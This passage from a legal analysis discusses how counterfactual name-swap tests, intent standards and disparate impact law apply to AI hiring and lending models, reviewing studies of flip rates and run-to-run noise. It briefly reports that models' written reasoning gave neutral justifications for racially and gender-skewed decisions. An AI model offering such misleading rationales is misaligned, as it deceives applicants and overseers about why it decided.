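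A court needs a standard of fair treatment to conclude that the employer broke the law, as Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say. But when a model lowers an application's score because the application suggests that the applicant is Black, existing law supplies that standard, and A does not have to defend a new theory. They make a similar point about a notice that reads "No women need apply". They think judging it wrong still depends on moral reasoning, but people overlook the reasoning because they agree on the answer.

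People need a theory when they disagree about what to hold fixed. Treating A's career gap as a fact about her record, rather than as part of being a mother, is a decision about what employers owe mothers. Having an algorithm raise its predictions for students whose teachers wrote prejudiced letters is likewise a decision about what those students are owed. Rerunning the algorithm with only race changed can show that race affects the prediction, but not whether the correction is fair.

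The objection is also a good reason to distrust an employer that presents a lack of flips as proof that its model is fair, because the result covers only the signals the tester changed. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an employer who refuses to hire anyone, male or female, who dresses androgynously. Changing an applicant's sex would not change the outcome, so a flip test would find no discrimination. They still consider it sex discrimination because the rule enforces ideas about how men and women ought to look.

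## The views that look to human purpose or to group outcomes

Suppose two employers use models that each take four points off A's score for her name. One employer asked its developer to mark down Black applicants. The other bought its model from a vendor and never learned that names affect the scores. A flip test gives the same result for both. Some people think only the first employer discriminated, because discrimination requires a human purpose. Others think a flip test misses the main problem, because a model can reject a large part of a protected group even when no decision flips.

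### The case for requiring purpose

On the first view, A's loss is discrimination only if somebody held her race against her. She would have lost just as much if the second employer's model had taken four points off for an unusual font instead. The employer used a bad model but did not decide that Black applicants were worth less.

In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues from the statute's text that to "discriminate against" someone ordinarily means to notice a difference and choose to prefer others because of it. On this reading, a lender cannot discriminate based on differences that never mattered to it and that it may not have known about. Eyer, by contrast, would count the difference in treatment itself as discrimination.

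American constitutional law prohibits only purposeful discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity did not by itself violate equal protection, and that the challengers had to trace the test to a racially discriminatory purpose.

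In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court defined purpose narrowly. Massachusetts ranked qualified veterans above all other candidates for state jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest mark in one exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislature must have known that the rule would keep women out of good jobs, but the Court held that this knowledge was not enough to show purpose. The legislature had to have chosen the rule at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

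An all-else-equal flip test would not have helped Feeney either, because a man with her score and no military service would also have ranked sixth.

Both cases concerned governments, the only bodies the equal-protection guarantee binds. A city that screens applicants with a model must comply with both that guarantee and Title VII. A private employer must comply only with the statutes, so *Feeney* applies to it by analogy.

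### When nobody chose the model's response

Several human choices could supply a purpose in A's case. The developer may have written an instruction to mark down certain names, or the employer may have asked a language model to find people who would fit in with an all-white team. Someone may also have picked a neutral input because it tracks race. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that this last choice is intentional discrimination, and gives the example of an employer who targets workers with a particular pension status, assuming they are older.

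But a model can learn a four-point deduction from its training data without anyone making such a choice. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) consider the intent standard unworkable for AI systems, and perhaps incoherent. Complex models are hard to explain in a way that would let a court infer what a human being intended. A language model can give reasons for rejecting A, but they may not fully explain how it reached its answer, and they are not the employer's reasons.

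In *Discriminatory Intent and the Taming of Brown* (1989), the law professor David Strauss discussed making purpose more concrete by imagining the groups reversed. Here, the question is whether the employer would have kept a model that took four points off for white applicants' names. This counterfactual concerns the employer's choice of model rather than the model's decision about A. Nobody can rerun that choice, so a court would need evidence of the employer's conduct. If the employer once withdrew a model within a week because it marked down white applicants, and then spent a year using one that marked down Black applicants, A would have good evidence of purpose.

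### Keeping a model after an audit

Suppose the employer learns from an audit in March that names like A's lower an applicant's score by four points, and it keeps using the model until December.

*AFSCME v. Washington* (1985) supports the employer. Washington State commissioned a study that found that jobs held mainly by women paid about 20% less than jobs of similar worth held mainly by men. The state continued to set pay by market rates. A federal appeals court relied on *Feeney* to hold that awareness of the gap did not prove intent to discriminate. The court also did not want to penalize employers for commissioning such studies.

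A could answer that the state paid men and women in the same job the same wage, so changing an employee's sex would have changed nothing. By contrast, her employer's audit found that changing the name changes the score, and since March the employer has knowingly applied a rule that marks down names because they suggest Black applicants. She could also cite *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), in which a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court treated this as intentional discrimination even though the company said it wanted to protect unborn children. So an employer that deliberately uses sex or race discriminates intentionally even without a hostile motive. However, the battery maker wrote its own rule, and a court would have to decide whether knowingly keeping a rule that a model has learned should be treated the same way.

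The cost of removing the deduction also matters. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer who refuses an alternative with no drawbacks is more likely to have wanted the unequal result. The office was discussing disparate impact, but the inference also fits A's case. If the employer could hide names at no cost and predict job performance just as well, its refusal would be hard to explain innocently. If hiding them required a new vendor, the expense would be an innocent explanation.

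One problem with relying on knowledge in this way is that an audit in March does not help an applicant rejected in February, and an employer that never runs an audit never acquires the knowledge. The Title VII opinion may complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

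### State laws on intent and effect

Texas has written the purpose standard into its AI law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent.

The Act does not mention flips. A could argue that her flip is stronger evidence than a disparate impact, because it shows how the model treated one application rather than how two groups fared. But only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so she would have to persuade that office to bring the case. She could still bring her own claims under Title VII and the Texas Labor Code. The Act also offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, so they have less reason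 to avoid testing.

Illinois chose the opposite standard. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, which took effect the same day, forbids employers from using AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An applicant there would have less need to prove intent.

### A model that passes every flip test

People who look to group outcomes worry most about models that never receive a person's race. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model learns that borrowers who shop at certain retailers, use certain banks or live in certain areas are more likely to default. Those facts predict default partly because segregation and unequal inherited wealth tie them to race. The model can therefore recreate racial categories without using them, which scholars call proxy discrimination.

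The following figures are invented to show how large the effect can be. A bank's model receives each applicant's finances and home district, but no name or race. Applicants from the two districts, North and South, have equally strong finances. The model approves 70% of those from North and 30% of those from South, whatever their race.

| | Approvals in North | Approvals in South | All approvals |
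|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 140 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| White applicants | 560 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |

Swapping the name or recorded race on all 2,000 applications flips no decisions, because the model receives neither. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants is only 0.61 times the rate for white applicants. If both rates had been 62%, another 240 Black applicants would have received loans. By comparison, if scores are evenly spread, the four-point deduction in A's case keeps only 40 of every 1,000 applicants who receive it off the shortlist.

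If the tester instead changed every South applicant's recorded district to North, about 40 in every 100 would gain a loan. But district is not a protected characteristic, and the bank already admits that it uses it. The dispute is over whether the bank may do so.

Deleting the district field may not solve the problem. Banks and colleagues point out that race is also associated with schooling, health, tastes and speech, so models trained on more varied data will learn more proxies for race. A whole application given to a language model without the name may still include the applicant's college, neighbourhood and hobbies.

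The approval rates do not settle the case either, because South applicants might default more often for some reason that their finances do not reveal, which would give the bank a business reason to use district. Under disparate impact law, a court therefore considers whether the bank can justify using district and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the bank drops district, retrains the model and still makes 1,000 loans with the same default rate, but approves 46% of Black applicants and 54% of white ones. The ratio rises to 0.85, and the old model becomes much harder to defend.

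A fair overall result for a group does not excuse every step that led to it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with nearly 80% of white candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence against claims by candidates who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals even when their claim relies on group figures.

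### Why algorithms may suit disparate impact

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for the people it was designed to police. Many scholars have argued the opposite, because models can reproduce past discrimination and nobody can fully explain how a complex model reaches a decision.

Their first reason is that algorithms are more consistent than managers. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood, tiredness or the time of day, and this variation obscures any pattern. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so an expert can run it on a large population, separate the results by race and apply an ordinary significance test. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, but Kim and Eisler argue that the overall pattern stays stable. They cite a study in which models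 evaluated about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

An expert can also replicate the process. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women, partly because they could not identify a common way in which thousands of managers had used their discretion. A model used for every applicant is a single practice, and a court in the Workday litigation described an AI screening system as a "unified policy". A claimant can propose an alternative to a model more easily than to a manager's judgment, because an expert can remove the district field and measure the difference.

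The last property, which Kim and Eisler call "flatness", is that a model applies one set of weights to one set of inputs, whereas a manager's decision mixes formal criteria with emotion, workplace culture and unconscious bias. Kim and Eisler describe the human mind as the original black box. Disparate impact developed as a way to judge decisions by their results when nobody could see how they were made, and the same approach works for a neural network. A company that cannot explain its own model may find it harder to show that the model is related to the job.

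Kim and Eisler attribute the lack of successful lawsuits to missing information, since applicants often do not know that a model rejected them and see only their own result. They would let testers sue after submitting fictitious applications, give regulators a right to audit results, and require companies to report outcomes by group. They base the reporting proposal on the workforce figures that larger American employers file with the EEOC each year. But in July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending that requirement, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

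Their argument is more convincing about proving a disparity than about winning a case. If a court accepted almost any business reason, a model trained to predict job performance would usually pass, even if the disparity were clear. An expert also needs to know or estimate each applicant's race, and federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking for it outside areas such as mortgages. Being able to rerun a model helps both kinds of claimant, because an expert with that access can both measure group outcomes and run a flip test.

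### What the federal government changed in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has moved sharply towards the purpose view. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. As Banks and colleagues report, it also told them to reconsider pending cases and look for ways to override state protections. The main measures are these:

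| Measure | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281, April 2025 | Directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible | Statutes, court precedents and private lawsuits |
| Justice Department rule, December 2025 | Removes disparate impact from the department's Title VI rules, which cover organizations it funds | The ban on intentional discrimination by those organizations |
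| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, April 2026 | Removes the "effects test" from federal credit regulations | The courts' power to interpret the credit statute |
| Title VII opinion, 9 June 2026 | Tells the EEOC to treat disparate impact as a sign of likely intent | Title VII itself, private claims and state law |
| Credit opinion, 12 June 2026 | Tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination | The courts' power to disagree, and separate housing and state laws |

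These measures differ in practical force. Since 2001, private claimants have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which forbids discrimination in federally funded programmes. That left enforcement to agencies, so the Justice Department's rule ends the last means of enforcing disparate-impact claims against organizations it funds. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

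Title VII claimants can still go to court themselves. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reads the June opinion as binding only the EEOC, which requested it. Kim and Eisler add that a later administration could overrule it. But CBS News expects it to make claims filed with the agency harder to win, and an applicant without the EEOC's support may struggle to pay for experts. In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

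The Title VII opinion turns the group-outcomes view into a version of the purpose view. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear disparate-impact claims will select by race to balance their numbers, and that the Constitution does not allow the government to encourage this. It concludes that unequal results should lead to liability only when they point strongly to intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar limit for voting-rights claims.

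A court would struggle to reconcile this reading with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that created disparate-impact liability. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer there even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that there was at least a serious risk of such intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) objects that employers block qualified workers with requirements unrelated to the job, and gives AI résumé reviews as one example.

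Credit law gives claimants less to rely on. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute on discrimination in lending, does not expressly address disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers such claims. The FTC says it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's rule, which took effect on 21 July. Even if they don't, the Act protects lenders who follow the CFPB's official rules in good faith, so a bank could try to use the rule as a defence. For home loans, a claimant can turn to the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

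ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because those students were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group that a neutral policy allegedly targets must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The decision could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If purpose alone is enough, an employer that adjusts its model to help one group could face a claim from another group that still does well overall.

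### A clean flip test as a shield

As disparate-impact claims become harder to bring, claimants have more reason to frame their cases as disparate treatment. They already had a financial reason, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. More cases may therefore depend on a flip test.

Defendants can run the same test. The bank in the lending example could swap the race on all 2,000 applications, report that no decision changed and argue that race was not a but-for cause of any rejection. The Office of Legal Counsel makes the legal argument in its credit opinion, reasoning that changing a protected characteristic cannot alter a decision that ignores it. If courts also rejected disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, those applicants would have no claim under it for the 240 missing loans.

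In the same opinion, the office limits this protection by accepting that choosing a proxy for its link to a protected characteristic is intentional discrimination. If the bank's managers chose district because they wanted fewer Black borrowers, the model would still pass the flip test, but the bank would have discriminated intentionally. A claimant would need the bank's emails and design records to show why the managers chose district, because rerunning the model would not reveal their reason.

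A test that finds no flips also covers only the signals the tester changed, and a small sample can miss a real effect. If 1% of decisions would flip, a test of 100 randomly chosen decisions has a 37% chance of finding none, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. At a bank with 20,000 applicants, that 1% is 200 people. In a hiring case, the claimant should also ask for the scores, because a deduction that flips no decision, like B's, may still support a motivating-factor claim.

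In Britain, a clean flip test would help the bank against a claim of direct discrimination, but the bank would still have to justify using district if applicants claimed indirect discrimination.

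## How often AI decisions flip, and how much of that is chance

When researchers change only the name on a job application, most language models change their yes-or-no decision in 0% to 15% of cases. In recent models, these changes go both ways and nearly cancel out. When one group gains overall, it is more often women or Black applicants than men or white applicants. But many models change some answers even when the application stays the same, so a flip rate means little until the tester has measured that variation.

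### The main hiring experiments

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They replaced names, pronouns and other signs of identity to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models read the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video interview, then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The researchers varied the set-up only for GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines, withheld the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

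In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave each of about 361,000 fictitious résumés one randomly chosen name and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. Compared with white men with similar résumés, white women scored 0.22 points higher on average, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of a job would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a white man's, and a Black woman's 1.7 points higher. Each résumé was scored under only one name, so the study measures average gaps and can't show whether a different name would have flipped the decision on any one résumé.

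Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, submitted each application under two names. They created 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings and asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to call the candidate. The table gives their counts for five of the models, with flip rates calculated from them.

| Model and release year | Yes only under the white name | Yes only under the Black name | Flip rate | White minus Black callback rate |
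|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120B, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

GPT-5.4 mini flipped more often than GPT-3.5 but favoured neither group overall. Gao and colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with matching answers. If race made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to favour either name. In that case, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.4 mini's 871 to 904 would occur more than 40% of the time, while one as uneven as GPT-3.5's 953 to 443 would almost never occur. Of the 13 models released since 2024, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those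 nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

Even the GPT-3.5 figures are weaker evidence for one applicant than they look. In 443 pairs the Black name did better, perhaps because the model reacted to something about the two particular names. If such reactions favor each race equally often, they also explain about 443 of the 953 pairs in which the Black name did worse. Race is the likely explanation for the other 510, or 54%. An applicant whose only evidence was one flip from this model could therefore show, but only narrowly, that race was more likely than not the reason.

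Some earlier studies suggested that employers could remove such gaps by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in bare tests but fails in realistic ones. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for these decisions. Hiding names did not fully remove the gaps, because models also responded to membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Finding no gap with short, simplified prompts may therefore be weak evidence about the system an employer actually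 uses.

Fewer tests cover the strongest models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on ten kinds of decision such as hiring, lending and sentencing. Changing names or other signs of identity flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-5.2. Each model was tested on only about 100 of these changes, so a model with a true flip rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no flips. Changing the prestige of a credential flipped 5.8% of decisions overall and 10.9% of hiring decisions, but prestige is not a protected characteristic.

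Basu and Chakraborty cite higher flip rates, from 5.4% to 13%, in a test of 18 models that graded the work of contact-centre staff. The testers also changed things like the worker's style and past record, so those rates do not measure the effect of protected characteristics alone.

The conventional scoring model that Barach tested on census records behaved differently from the recent language models. Its protected fields raised the advantaged group's scores by an average of 7.5 points and lowered the disadvantaged group's by 8.0. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people who lost a favourable outcome because of those fields. A reviewer who chose decisions by group membership would have found only 6% of them.

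### Why the studies disagree about direction

Part of the explanation is how developers train the models. Barach's model learned to predict income from records in which 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned more than $50,000, so it reproduced that gap. Language models learn from text that contains similar patterns, but developers then train them further to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that this further training first pushed models past neutrality to favour Black and female candidates, and has since brought some of them back. Their results fit that account, but they did not examine the developers' training methods, and only one of the models they tested dates from 2023.

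That one model is GPT-3.5, which the other two large experiments also tested, with different results. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, and white candidates. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and marked down Black men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured both women and racial minorities. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some of the differences. The tasks also differed. One experiment asked for a single word about an entry-level candidate, and the model's answer was yes for 91% of them. Another asked for a written summary and several ratings of an experienced teacher.

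Results also depend on how the tester signals race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Depending on the signal, a tester could reach opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured. Names also signal more than race, as critics of these tests point out.

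Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking a model to rank applicants together instead of rating them separately made about as much difference as changing the names.

A result also depends on which groups the tester compares. In *FAIRE* (2025), another test of résumé screening, GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants and Llama 3.3 70B marked them down, which a comparison of Black and white names would have missed. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. On two of the résumés, one model scored the versions with Black, Hispanic and white names all higher than the nameless copy. Another model scored all three lower on a résumé from an underqualified applicant. An applicant who compared her result only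 with the nameless copy's could mistake the effect of having any name for the effect of her race.

An employer also cannot rely on a model's good record in another field. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets in areas such as medicine, law, recruitment and education, and found that low bias in one area did not predict low bias in another. A published audit of "the same model" is therefore weak evidence for either side in A's case. The useful test is one run on her own application with the employer's model version, instructions and settings.

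### Measuring the noise floor

The first version of applicant A always scores 57 under her own name and 61 under the other, so her noise floor is zero. For a model whose answers vary, a tester can estimate the floor by submitting the same application many times and counting how often two runs disagree. Suppose ten runs under A's own name give six rejections and four acceptances. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, so the estimated floor is 24/45, or 53%. If the model rejects her 60% of the time, the true floor is 48%, and more runs would bring the estimate closer to it.

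In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied this method to medical decisions. They wrote 16 descriptions of patients and ran each one ten times unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to a model's size or developer. A 6% flip rate after a name change would therefore be far below the rate for identical runs in some of these models and more than twice that rate in another.

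One person's floor can also be far from the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 75 of the 96 questions (16 patients, six decisions each) the same way all ten times, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21. If hiring models behave similarly, an employer that reports an average floor of 9% has not shown that A's own floor is 9%. A's floor could be zero, which would make a single flip strong evidence, or close to 50%, which would make a flip almost worthless as evidence.

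How often answers flip by chance also depends on the settings. At temperature zero, three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same input, but a model they rented over the internet still did so in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut Claude Haiku 4.5's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But voting also changes the system, so an employer that rejected A on a single run cannot defend that rejection by showing how a vote of five would have turned out.

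Many people would subtract the floor from the flip rate and treat what is left as the effect of the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Let p be the chance of rejection under one name and q the chance under the other. If the runs are independent, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the sum of the two names' noise floors, so the flip rate equals the average of the two floors plus the square of the name's effect. In A's case, both floors are 48% and the effect is 20 percentage points. Since 0.2² is 0.04, the flip rate is 52%. The 20-point effect adds only four points to the flip rate, and a 10-point effect would add one.

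Comparing the flip rate with the floor is more misleading if the tester measures the floor under only one name. Suppose the model rejects an applicant in 50% of runs under her own name and 10% under the other. Two runs under her own name disagree 50% of the time, so the floor is 50%. Two runs under different names also disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). A report that her decision "flips no more often than chance" would be accurate, even though her name makes rejection five times as likely. The tester should instead compare the two rejection rates directly, or count how many flips go each way, as Gao and colleagues did.

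Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated every answer as fixed, but models run on a provider's servers can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting. Some of the flips they counted may therefore be noise. Such noise would add about equally many flips in each direction, so it cannot easily explain the lopsided counts, but it might explain part of the balanced ones.

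### Trivial edits and the order of the options

A model can give the same answer every time it reads the same text and still react to details that should not matter. Testers measure this by making a trivial edit instead of rerunning the identical text. Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or swapped one word for a synonym in 300 cases, and about 5% of decisions flipped, more than twice the average rate for changes of identity. They made the trivial edits to a separate set of cases, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a court that heard only that "2% of decisions flip when the name changes" would be misled about the name's effect.

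The order in which a prompt lists the possible answers can matter much more. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options instead of writing text. Companies have begun to use these models for tasks such as scoring job candidates. The researchers asked each question twice and swapped the first two options the second time. The swap changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. Repeating the test with the questions shuffled changed only 0.52% of decisions.

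The 72.6% comes from the worst topic for one very small model that had not been trained for this task, and the questions concerned stereotypes, not hiring. Jev, a commercial model, changed at most 2.1% of its choices on any topic, and one open model was built so that order could not affect its choices. Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help. One mid-sized model changed 40% to 67% of its answers with reasoning and 18% to 27% without it.

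A tester must therefore keep the options in the same order under both names. If A's own application listed "reject" first and the renamed copy listed "shortlist" first, the order alone could produce or hide a flip. The tester could also repeat the comparison in each order.

If A's result varies between identical reruns, it is uncertain whether her name caused her rejection. If her result is stable across reruns but would also flip after a trivial edit, such as a changed synonym or comma, her name did cause the rejection, but the model may have responded to it as an arbitrary piece of text and not as a sign of race. The employer can then argue that its model is erratic but does not discriminate. A can reply by testing many names from each group.

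### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench to separate noise from bias. They gave four models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta, six versions of each profile, one for each combination of race and sex. The 7,909 decisions covered 24 hiring profiles, 12 loan applications and 12 medical cases. Prompts ranged from a request for an immediate decision to one that told the model to imagine an advocate and a sceptic debating the case.

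Almost all of the apparent disparity in an early draft was an artefact of comparing six numbers with two. The draft reported that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and presented this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even when they all vary only by chance. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores that vary along a bell curve, the ratio expected from chance alone is 2.534/1.128, or about 2.25.

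Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model has a 10% chance of rejecting each version of an application, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, and six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. This is one reason a high share of flippable decisions can partly reflect how many versions the tester tried.

Morla and colleagues corrected the error by comparing the gap across six versions with the gap that chance alone would produce across six runs. Under the old comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt had a gap larger than the noise. Under the new one, only 10 did, and most of those involved a model that barely varied between runs, which makes the ratio of gap to noise unreliable.

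A gap no wider than noise could still favour the same group every time, so they also used a randomization test. The test shuffles the six group labels within each profile, recalculates each group's average score, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how often random labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If the names don't affect the scores, the real gap should be similar to those from the shuffles.

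After a correction for multiple tests, four of 34 combinations failed this check, all in hiring. They involved Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In each, names that suggest a white man had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. The effect was less than a third of the typical variation between identical runs, but it could still matter near a cut-off. One model, with one prompt, advanced 50.0% of the applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. This was the only combination with a ratio (0.77) below the four-fifths mark.

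The direction of the effect is uncertain because the test shows that the labels matter somewhere but not which group differs, and with five names per group, one odd name can affect the average. Morla and colleagues also report a near miss in which names that suggest a Black man scored lowest. However, white men's names also came last overall in a second set of 12 hiring profiles that the researchers added later, which supports the finding. The results for loans and medical cases make a large effect unlikely, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one.

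### The chance that the name caused A's rejection

In the sampled version of A's case, the model rejects her in 60% of runs under her own name and 40% under the other. Even if she could measure this noise perfectly, she received only one rejection, and to prove but-for cause she has to show that she would more likely than not have made the shortlist in that run under the other name.

The model could have processed her application on any of, say, 100 possible occasions, each with its own random draws and server conditions. It would reject her on 60 of them under her own name and shortlist her on 60 of them under the other name. These two groups of 60 must share at least 20 occasions and can share at most 60. Her actual rejection was one of the 60 under her own name, so the chance that the model would have shortlisted her under the other name on that occasion is between 20/60 and 60/60, or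 between one third and one.

With p and q again standing for the chance of rejection under her own name and the other name, and p larger than q, the bounds are

(p − q)/p ≤ chance that the name caused the rejection ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

If the run under the other name would have been independent of the real one, the chance is 1 − q, the share of runs in which the other name makes the shortlist. For A that is 60%, which equals her own rejection rate only by coincidence.

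| Rejected under own name | Rejected under other name | Lowest possible chance | Chance if runs are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (applicant A) | 40% | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 20% | 22% |

The applicant in the second row meets the civil standard under any assumption about the runs, and the applicant in the third row cannot meet it. A may or may not meet it, because her range includes 50%. More runs would not settle which, because they would only make the 60% and the 40% more precise.

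The lower bound exceeds one half only when the rejection rate under the applicant's own name is more than double the rate under the other name. American courts have used a similar rule in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who blamed a drug for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk. Applying that rule to a hiring model would be an argument by analogy, and it would be harsh on A because it would treat the lowest figure in her range as the true one.

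Where A falls within the range depends on whether the software would have drawn the same random number under the other name. Suppose it picks a number between 0 and 1 and rejects her if the number is below 0.6, but under the other name rejects her only if it is below 0.4. If the number would have been the same, the name made a difference only for draws between 0.4 and 0.6. Those are one third of the draws that lead to rejection, so A loses. If the software would have drawn a new number, she would have had a 60% chance of avoiding rejection under the other name, so she wins.

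Reusing the same random number after changing the name works for a model that answers with a single word, and it might seem to fit the test in *Bostock*, which changes one thing at a time. But a model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning draws a new number for every token, and a different name could change an early word. The later numbers would then be used to pick from different words, so the result may be close to that of a fresh run. No court has had to choose between reusing the same numbers and drawing new ones.

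If the employer had recorded the random numbers and could reproduce the other conditions, nobody would need to estimate a probability. In the one-word case, a recorded draw of 0.55 would show that A lost her place because of her name, and a draw of 0.20 would show that the model would have rejected her anyway.

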